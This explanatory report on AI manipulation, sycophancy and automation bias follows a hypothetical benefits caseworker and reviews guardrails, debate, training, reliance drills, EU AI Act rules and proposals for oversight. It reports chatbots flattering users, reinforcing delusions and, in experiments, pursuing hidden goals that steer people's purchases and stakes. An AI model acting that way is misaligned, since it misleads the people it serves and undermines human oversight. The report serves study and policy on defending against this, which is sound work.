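A checker that flags fewer than about 23 of the 100 errors would leave her worse off than no checker, even though all its flags are correct. The office can't learn this from a supplier's accuracy figures. It would have to give some caseworkers the assistant alone and others the assistant with the checker, and compare their decisions.

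In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a false argument more easily than a dishonest one can defend it. Debate has the best evidence of the automated checks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that human judges became more accurate after hearing a debate. Weaker AI judges did not, which is a reason not to save Ruth's time by having a cheaper model judge instead. If developers reward debaters for winning, the debaters may learn to win by piling up claims, which is how AI persuades people elsewhere. Limiting the length of arguments and requiring every claim to cite a line in the file would make that harder.

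Finally, a guardrail can be as simple as an extra instruction in the prompt. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* tested such instructions on seven models, against the seven reasoning weaknesses in Aydin's CCS-7 list. The instructions told a model to think before answering and to verify important information, with wording adapted to each weakness. The table shows how much the instructions changed five of the weaknesses, from the worst result among the models to the best.

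| Weakness | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a false role | 90% less | 100% less |
| Inventing references | No change | 100% less |
| Drifting over a long conversation | 6% less | 84% less |
| Reacting to emotional wording | 70% more | 96% less |
| Repeating false claims from supplied material | 135% more | No change |

Telling a model to state its true role is a narrow instruction that it can follow from the prompt alone. Verifying a claim requires something to check it against, and Aydin suggests that instructions backfire when the model lacks this. That fits the last row, where six of the seven models got worse. But he counted the false claims that models echoed, and a model told to check a claim may repeat it to reject it. If the count includes such cases, it exaggerates the harm. The paper also reports the worst model's rise as 30% to 71% in one place and 40% to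 88% in another.

None of these trials measured whether people made better decisions with the guarded model. An office could use Aydin's method as a cheap first test, running the same claims with and without the instruction, and then test whether any instruction that passes improves caseworkers' decisions.

### Approval, profit and paternalism

A company that sells a chatbot wants people to like the chatbot and come back to it, and those are also the easiest things to measure. OpenAI's pre-launch trials track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These don't measure whether a user leaves with a false belief. Developers sometimes give up engagement on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI cut back on phrases like "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to send another message. But when users objected to its plan to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, it kept the model for another six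 months.

Ruth's office is in a better position than the user of a free chatbot because it pays for correct decisions and can test for them. If a supplier will lose the contract when caseworkers accept wrong advice, it has a reason to make its assistant frank, even if the caseworkers like it less.

The opposite worry is that developers will train models to override users' choices for their own good. In a passage of the current Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user. In another example, described by Clubic, a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask one question, and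 place the order if they confirm.

Refusing to agree is different from refusing to help, which mostly answers the charge of paternalism. If a chatbot tells Ruth that her manager may have had another reason for leaving her out, she can still disagree, but if it refuses to write her resignation letter, it takes a choice away from her or at least makes it harder. The case for holding back is stronger when someone shows signs of delusion or mania. Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have required its models to acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing the false idea.

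Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. Ruth's letter is a difficult case. By the third week she is sure that her manager wants to get rid of her, so if the chatbot asks whether she really wants to resign, she will say yes. The chatbot had a better chance to help on the first evening, when she knew only that she had missed a meeting. It could have asked why she missed it without withholding anything she wanted.

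## Training people and keeping them in practice

If a chatbot doesn't ask why Ruth missed the meeting, she has to notice that it has heard only her side. Training might help her do that, and she could use what she learned with any AI system. Short lessons change how people answer tests, but some make people doubt good advice as well as bad. Researchers have also mostly tested people right after the lesson.

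### A three-minute lesson

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested the rule that people should think about a problem themselves before turning to AI, then check important claims against an independent source before acting on them. The lesson teaching this rule also covers five principles: awareness, integrity (checking that information is authentic), judgement, ethical responsibility and transparency (recording how one reached a decision).

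Aydin recruited 151 Americans online and randomly chose 76 of them to take the three-minute lesson. The other 75 spent three minutes learning about ordinary computer security, such as passwords and backups. Everyone then answered the same 18 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the probability of a gap at least that large if the lesson had no effect (p).

| Principle | Think First lesson | Computer security lesson | p |
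|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 62.0 | 57.8 | 0.17 |
| Integrity | 54.4 | 43.4 | 0.001 |
| Judgement | 84.7 | 76.0 | 0.064 |
| Ethical responsibility | 52.0 | 36.0 | 0.046 |
| Transparency | 84.2 | 81.3 | 0.64 |
| All questions | 65.3 | 57.4 | 0.002 |

The overall gain of 7.9 percentage points is between one and two extra correct answers. With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13 points. The relative gains sound larger, at 44% for ethics and 25% for integrity, partly because the comparison group scored so low on those questions. The ethics result is also fragile, because even if the lesson had no effect, five separate tests would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p below 0.05.

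The integrity result is stronger, and the questions resemble Ruth's work. In one question, people read a claim that an organisation publishes a list of 50 brilliant women in AI ethics, next to a text from the organisation that gave the number as 100. With both texts on the screen, about 51% of those who had taken the lesson answered correctly, compared with 37% of the others. But the lesson had told the first group minutes earlier to check whether numbers match across sources, so the test partly measured whether they followed that instruction.

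The ethics score has a similar problem, because Aydin counted answers as good if they fitted values the lesson recommended, such as fairness and consent. He also reports that fewer trained people chose to monitor "high-risk" employees' emails more closely (22.4%, compared with 32.0%). He calls this difference significant, but in groups of this size a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

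Participants in the trial chose answers to questions about statements and scenarios, but didn't work with an AI assistant. Someone who picks the careful answer in a quiz may still accept a recommendation when tired. Aydin also didn't retest anyone later. He acknowledges these limits, yet in his later risk framework he cites the trial as confirming that such measures make people less susceptible to manipulation through AI, which the trial didn't test.

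Always checking is also impractical. If Ruth needs five minutes to check an income figure against the bank statements, checking all forty claims would take more than three hours a day. The full protocol requires independent checks only for high-impact information, so the office would have to teach her to recognise it.

### Inoculation and general distrust

Inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. In the game *Bad News*, for instance, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. Researchers judge such training by discernment, the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones, so training that makes people doubt both equally doesn't count as an improvement.

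Results conflict on whether training helps people tell true from false. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which lessons about emotional manipulation taught people to identify the technique but improved their discernment only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense because honest people use emotional language too, and a true warning about contaminated food should frighten its readers.

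Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this problem in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies found in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and told them that a claim can use these strategies and still be true. The 749 American participants received either the full briefing, part of it, a reminder about accuracy or nothing, then rated true claims and false ones written by AI.

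The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on topics that people called unfamiliar and 0.04 on familiar ones, but people rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced those ratings. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all the groups, so the briefing did not make people more distrustful in general. Only 85% of people finished the long briefings, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated. The paper's title overstates these results.

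The team also gave the briefing to a language model that simulated survey respondents. Its discernment rose by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain among real people. An office that tested a course only on simulated caseworkers could therefore badly overestimate the course's value.

Most research on inoculation uses posts and headlines, which people can judge one at a time. In a conversation, manipulative replies come mixed with helpful ones, and the user has to respond as they arrive. *AI Watchdog* therefore treats it as an open question whether inoculation works in conversations.

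### Warnings before a conversation

There is better evidence for a plain warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a warning that language models make honest mistakes, but can also have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Their views moved 48% less than other participants' (margin of error 37% to 60%), though this reduction averaged only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no clear further effect.

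General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people could tell which advice to trust. Every chatbot in the experiments had instructions to change the person's mind, so we don't know whether warned people would also have resisted honest advice. People also read the warning only once, just before a single conversation.

Other warnings have been less effective. The students who accepted flawed suggestions for their research proposals had all seen a notice that AI can make mistakes. TRR 318, a research centre in Paderborn, reports a study by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

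What the warnings said may explain the difference. Learning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them gives people a reason to discount its arguments, but if they learn only that AI makes mistakes, they still don't know which answers to doubt. When Ruth's assistant misleads her, it is mostly by mistake, so a warning like Orchinik and Rand's would probably help her less than it helped people who faced a persuasive chatbot.

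### Courses in AI literacy

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Another 17 read only a general introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with access to answers ChatGPT had actually given, half of which were wrong.

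| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance, but the rise in rejecting right ones was significant. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.37 with the full text and 0.73 with the introduction. The students had become more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling good answers from bad. With only 36 students the evidence is weak, but this is the pattern an office should fear most from a general course.

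More specific lessons may work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people over-relied on an AI less often after reading a short explanation that its performance drops on unfamiliar kinds of data. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly want simple summaries of how a system will perform, because an 85% score on a technical benchmark means little to most users. Ruth's summary could include the assistant's poor record on self-employed claimants.

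Lessons can also teach people when not to ask an AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, with 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. Afterwards, people were less inclined than a comparison group to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions, but just as willing to ask the safer ones. The study measured intentions, and people may act differently when they are worried.

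Longer teaching has had mixed results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had attended a workshop used a language model better on science problems two days later. But class timetables at a single school determined who was in each group, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the model's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped without fully protecting them.

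Trained people may also be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups felt more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy did not change, so feeling influenced did not show whether the AI had helped or harmed them. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more than novices did. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining courses with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards, which would at least show students where the AI had misled them.

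### Reliance drills

An employer can provide that kind of feedback at work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose putting deliberate mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether staff reject them. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails companies send their own employees. Airports have long done something similar. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes software that projects images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of carry-on bags, so that managers can assess screeners and plan their training.

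In the benefits office, a drill could have five steps:

1. Choose the error. Ruth should be able to avoid it when working alone. Leaving out a driver's fuel costs would be suitable.
2. Assess the risk. Someone must be able to stop the drill before it harms a claimant, for example by having the software hold the decision letter. If that isn't possible, the office should use old claims in a training session.
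3. Run the drill without announcing when. For doctors who send AI-drafted emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest an error in about one email in a thousand. At forty claims a day, Ruth would get about nine drills a year.
4. Check for harm and debrief. The office corrects any wrong decision, explains the error to Ruth and reminds her that the assistant's advice is still worth considering.
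5. Respond in proportion. Hunter and colleagues suggest a simple warning at first, then a course on techniques such as checklists for people who keep missing errors.

The office should get its staff's agreement before it starts the drills. It should tell them that drills will happen, who will see the results and whether the results can affect their pay, but not which claims contain the errors. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make people anxious or drive them to unmonitored AI tools. They also propose letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. Ruth should have the same right when a claimant is about to lose his home.

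One missed error is weak evidence about a person. Suppose the office accepts that caseworkers will miss 20% of planted errors. A caseworker who misses them at exactly that rate still has a 26% chance of missing three or more out of nine. If a team of 20 misses 60 out of 180, when 36 would be expected at that rate, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the office should act. Hunter and colleagues think that widespread failure may be a sign of a fault in the system, and that the employer should then redesign how people make the decision or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

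The office should also track how often caseworkers reject good advice, because someone who rejects everything will pass every drill.

There is little evidence that drills work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students but didn't run it. The experiments in which feedback led people to reject a bad adviser far more often offer indirect support, since a drill would give Ruth such feedback on the same day. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also proposes training clinicians with intentionally wrong AI advice but does not test it.

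### Scheduled work without AI

Drills test whether Ruth catches errors, but she also needs to keep the skill she uses to catch them. The office could have her decide two claims a day without the assistant, or about 440 a year, picked at random so that she doesn't get only easy ones. If she is right on 80% of claims alone and 88% with the assistant, deciding those 440 alone would cause about 35 extra errors a year. She could avoid many of these by recording her own decision, then looking at the assistant's recommendation before sending the letter.

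The case for unaided practice rests on the evidence of deskilling. Performing well with AI is no substitute for it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), talking to AI helped people reject false claims at the time but built no lasting skill. This evidence doesn't show how much unaided practice a caseworker needs, so two claims a day is a guess, and the office should adjust it if her unaided score falls. She also needs to find out the right answers, or she may keep repeating her mistakes.

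### Who should carry the responsibility

Aydin calls people "Firewall Zero", the first and most adaptable layer of defence, and objects to security policies that treat staff mainly as a liability. An employee may notice that a request is odd even if nobody has seen one like it, whereas a filter catches what its designers expected. Guo, Ye and colleagues argue that persuasion strategies recur across topics and languages, so people who learn to recognise them could spot them in new claims.

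The argument against training is that it lets a company build a misleading product and then blame the people who believed it. Courses may also fall behind the technology, and no course would let people check claims as fast as a chatbot makes them. The MIT Media Lab says the responsibility lies in how people design and use these systems, and suggests that AI may be better for learning when it guides users through questions than when it gives them answers.

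Guo, Ye and colleagues ran a small test of whether defenders can keep up. They gave their playbook to a language model that was writing false claims, and readers simulated by language models rated the most believable set 0.26 points higher than claims written without it. Briefing the simulated readers lowered the ratings by more than the playbook had raised them. But the briefing had helped language models far more than it helped people, so the result gives little reason to think that trained people could keep up.

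It is fair to require training only of people who have the time, documents and authority to use it, and drills can help show whether they do. If 15 of 20 caseworkers miss the same planted error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload, and reprimanding one of them would fix neither. More training is reasonable for a caseworker who keeps missing errors that colleagues catch under the same conditions.

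People at home have no employer to run drills or set aside time for practice. A lesson on which health questions not to ask a chatbot might have helped the man who poisoned himself with bromide, but only if he had seen it before he asked. ChatGPT's developer could have shown him a warning when he asked.

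## Laws, company commitments and outside evaluation

People who use chatbots at home depend on the developer, and whoever checks the developer, to protect them. In the European Union, regulators can already fine companies whose AI manipulates people into serious harm, but the rules on human oversight won't apply until December 2027. Britain is outside the EU, so suppose Ruth and Daniel live in Dublin and her office there uses the same assistant.

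### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* split the ban into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody markets, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
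3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". It can cover a model that learned to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings. The guidelines exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the developer has taken suitable precautions. Sycophancy could be either covered or excluded. A developer that knows its chatbot reinforces users' delusions and does nothing would be in a much weaker position than one that tests for the problem and corrects it.

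The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. The Commission says that a system that incidentally states something false may not count as deceptive, particularly if the developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The error in Daniel's income would therefore probably not break Article 5, even if he lost his home because of it. The bromide case is harder to classify, because it involved health advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

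A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Like the general ban, it requires significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system weakened anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A chatbot that steered claimants like Daniel towards ruinous loans could break it, because the Commission counts extreme poverty, heavy debt and even temporary unemployment as such situations. Loneliness and personal grievances don't count, because anyone can experience them, so a chatbot that exploited Ruth's quarrel with her manager would be prohibited only if it met the four conditions of the general ban.

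### What counts as significant harm

The Act gives no figure. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up.

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that any fraud would be on her conscience, and she orders an identity check she would otherwise have skipped. If the office loses a few euros, the harm is too small to count as significant. If the check delays Daniel's rent for two months and his landlord evicts him, the harm could be significant, because harm to other people counts too. The same message could therefore be legal or illegal, depending on its likely consequences. DeepMind's researchers would call it a process harm either way, so a model can fail their test even when its output is legal.

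The threshold also protects some useful practices. The Commission lists security training that imitates scam emails among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. Reliance drills should also be unlikely to cause such harm, provided the office stops each planted error before it reaches a claimant.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can also face fines, so Ruth's office might not face any. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these authorities received their enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the ban began.

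### Keeping overseers aware of automation bias

Article 14 is closer to Ruth's everyday problem. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that determine whether people are entitled to essential public benefits. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, a system can still be high-risk when a human makes the final decision, because the human's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. So under the draft, Ruth's supplier couldn't exempt the assistant by arguing that it only recommends and she decides.

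Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The dates in the table come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

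| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as Ruth's assistant | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

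A system already on the market before the high-risk rules would start to apply to it is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems for public authorities, so the office should get the supplier's timetable in writing.

The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they only have to take measures that support such knowledge. The loss may be small, since some courses have achieved little. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

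Awareness is a weak requirement. The students in Tao and colleagues' study accepted flawed suggestions despite a notice that AI can make mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on suppliers. The supplier of Ruth's AI system can put a warning on her screen, but her employer decides whether she gets one minute or ten for each claim.

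For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. An office could apply the same rule to its most serious refusals, but only if the second caseworker decides before seeing the assistant's recommendation.

### The code of practice and company thresholds

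The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a developer could satisfy it without testing whether an AI system can lead a caseworker to buy an unnecessary identity check.

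Signatories must also assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four required roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Assigning these roles would help an investigator find out why a sycophantic update was released despite testers' doubts.

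AI companies disagree about whether their frameworks for severe risks should cover manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework covered severe harms that are measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold because it thought the capability was too poorly understood.

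Anthropic's reason has become less convincing, since researchers have measured persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people. OpenAI's reason is stronger for election campaigns, where much of the persuasive effect fades within months. But a framework that looks for sudden harm will tend to miss delusions and lost skills, which develop slowly. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should ask for the version that applied when the company released the model.

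### How experts rank overreliance

Attempts to rank the risks have a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth of 24 by severity over the next five years.

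The top of the severity scale was a catastrophe that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, so thousands of wrongly refused benefit claims would score very low. The two rankings also came from different groups, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, whereas everyone could choose a top three. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people.

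The study also put persuasion and manipulation under "dangerous capabilities", which tied for the highest severity score, and false information came fifth. So the results don't show that experts consider cognitive security unimportant. They do suggest that experts expect overreliance to cause less extreme harm than weapons or cyberattacks, which seems right.

Experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned users at most moderate responsibility. These are opinions about who should act, but they are a reason not to leave the problem to user training.

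### Companion chatbots and children

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of these chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material for those users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and reminders that the companion isn't human.

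In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like chatbots. Under the draft, users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a person would take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. This was a draft, and lawmakers change such rules quickly, so a provider has to check the current text wherever it operates.

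Reminders probably do little to reduce the effect of sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice worked about equally well whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. Reminders could still interrupt a long session or weaken an attachment, but that research didn't test either possibility.

Rules for minors also raise the question of who else needs protection. In their paper on vulnerability, Xu and colleagues want chatbots to respond to signs in the conversation, such as growing exclusivity or requests to confirm a suspicion. They object to relying on lists of vulnerable groups because an adult can become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis without appearing on any list. They also object to removing warmth from every chatbot, because some isolated people benefit from it and others would move to unsupervised products.

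That would suit Ruth better than an age check, but the chatbot would have to recognise the signs, and a false alarm could feel patronising. Xu and colleagues accept that age should still raise the level of protection. A chatbot can shape a child's idea of relationships without the child saying anything that looks like a warning sign.

EU law sets the limit for companion apps at significant harm. The Commission gives the example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It considers a human-like, engaging app unlikely to cause such harm if the app avoids manipulation and unhealthy attachment. A regulator would need to follow users for months to tell which description fits a product.

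### Proposals for outside checks

Steinhardt wants independent evaluations of how AI systems affect people's judgement, more openness about training incentives and about how models behave in long conversations, and clearer liability for harm.

Greater openness could have helped outside testers catch the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update. If the company had been required to announce beforehand that it would reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, testers would have known to look for flattery. They would also have needed access to the model before its release and the freedom to publish their findings, because the company could have ignored a private warning, as it did its own testers' doubts.

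Liability would give developers a reason to look for harm that their users don't complain about. But someone who loses €20 to a manipulative sales pitch won't hire a lawyer, even if a million others lose the same amount. A fixed minimum payment like California's, or a joint lawsuit, makes small losses worth pursuing. The rules would also have to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the supplier who wrote its instructions and the office that gave Ruth forty claims a day.

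In the newspaper *De Standaard*, the mathematician Ginis and Klein, a co-founder of Public AI, proposed a public registry of manipulation techniques, similar to the databases in which security researchers record software flaws. They also want developers to measure flattery, persuasive power and influence on behaviour before they release a model widely. They call for more transparency about systems that write for large audiences, especially when those systems personalise messages. Regulators already impose comparable safeguards on financial services, medical claims and advertising to children.

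Ginis and Klein point out two weaknesses in the comparison with software. A program has an intended function, so people can usually agree on what counts as a flaw, whereas legitimate persuasion is hard to tell from exploitation. Software also has owners who will pay to protect it, while human attention has no such owner. DeepMind's automated judge and its experts barely agreed on which replies contained manipulative cues, which supports the first point.

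A registry would be more useful if each entry were a test that others could repeat, such as swapping two suppliers' names. The entry could also record which models failed and whether the developer fixed them. It should leave out data on which replies changed people's minds, because that data would help fraudsters.

### Proof, free speech and token reviewers

Critics say that nobody can prove manipulation. The AI Act answers part of this, because it requires neither intent nor harm that has already happened. Regulators still need a plausible causal link, and experiments can provide one. They are less helpful to an individual who sues. If a chatbot's hidden goal makes a harmful choice more common, the chance that it caused one particular person's choice is at least:

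(rate with the hidden goal − rate without it) ÷ rate with the hidden goal

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 61.4% of purchase decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the chatbot had a hidden goal, compared with 28.3% when it didn't. The difference is 54% of the shifts seen with the hidden goal, just enough for a court that asks whether the hidden goal more likely than not caused a particular shift. In DeepMind's finance task, 60% of people staked their bonus after talking to a model with a covert goal, compared with 52% of those who read cards. The difference is only 13% of those who staked their bonus after talking to the model, so someone with no other evidence would lose the case, even though the model led at least 8 people in every 100 to stake money they wouldn't have staked after reading cards. A regulator can act on this harm without identifying those people, which is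 a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

A second objection is that rules on influence may cover lawful speech, since charities, newspapers and doctors all try to change what people do. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It also says ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Some cases are still hard, such as a political chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. If many of the claims are false, the chatbot may be using a deceptive technique, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and a voter's change of mind would rarely qualify. Most political persuasion will therefore fall outside the ban, which is probably better than having officials decide which arguments voters may hear. Requiring a chatbot to disclose who is paying for its advice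 would interfere with speech much less than banning the advice.

The objection about human reviewers is the most serious for Ruth's office. An employer could show her a warning about automation bias, give her an override button and record her approval, and she might still accept most of the wrong recommendations. The best reply is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could take that word seriously and ask how many planted errors the caseworkers caught under their normal workload. Article 14 doesn't specify such a test, so much depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret the requirement before December 2027.

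### What to ask a deployer for

An assessor doesn't have to wait for those standards. The organisation that uses the AI system, which the Act calls the deployer, should be able to produce:

- A description of the decision, with the errors that could enter at each stage, who would gain from them and how a person affected can appeal.
- The supplier's view of whether the system is high-risk, with its reasons, the model version and the date it went on the market.
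- The system prompt, and a list of anything the supplier or its partners sell that the assistant could recommend.
- Tests for manipulation and sycophancy in the same kind of work, with both the model's replies and what people did afterwards, and an explanation of the comparison group.
- Results of a reliance test, as raw counts of how often staff accepted right and wrong advice, next to their accuracy without AI.
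- The same results for different kinds of cases, such as self-employed claimants, and a count of errors that several people shared.
- Records of workload, time per case and overrides, with proof that staff can postpone a decision without a penalty.
- Results of reliance drills and unaided tests over time, including what the office changed after people missed errors.
- A sample of past approvals and refusals that qualified people decided again from the original documents.
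- A contract that requires the supplier to announce model updates and lets outsiders test the system, and the name of the person who can switch it off.

If time is short, the assessor should start with the raw counts from the reliance test. An office that has only a policy, a training certificate and a log of approvals can't show whether Ruth would have caught the mistake in Daniel's income.
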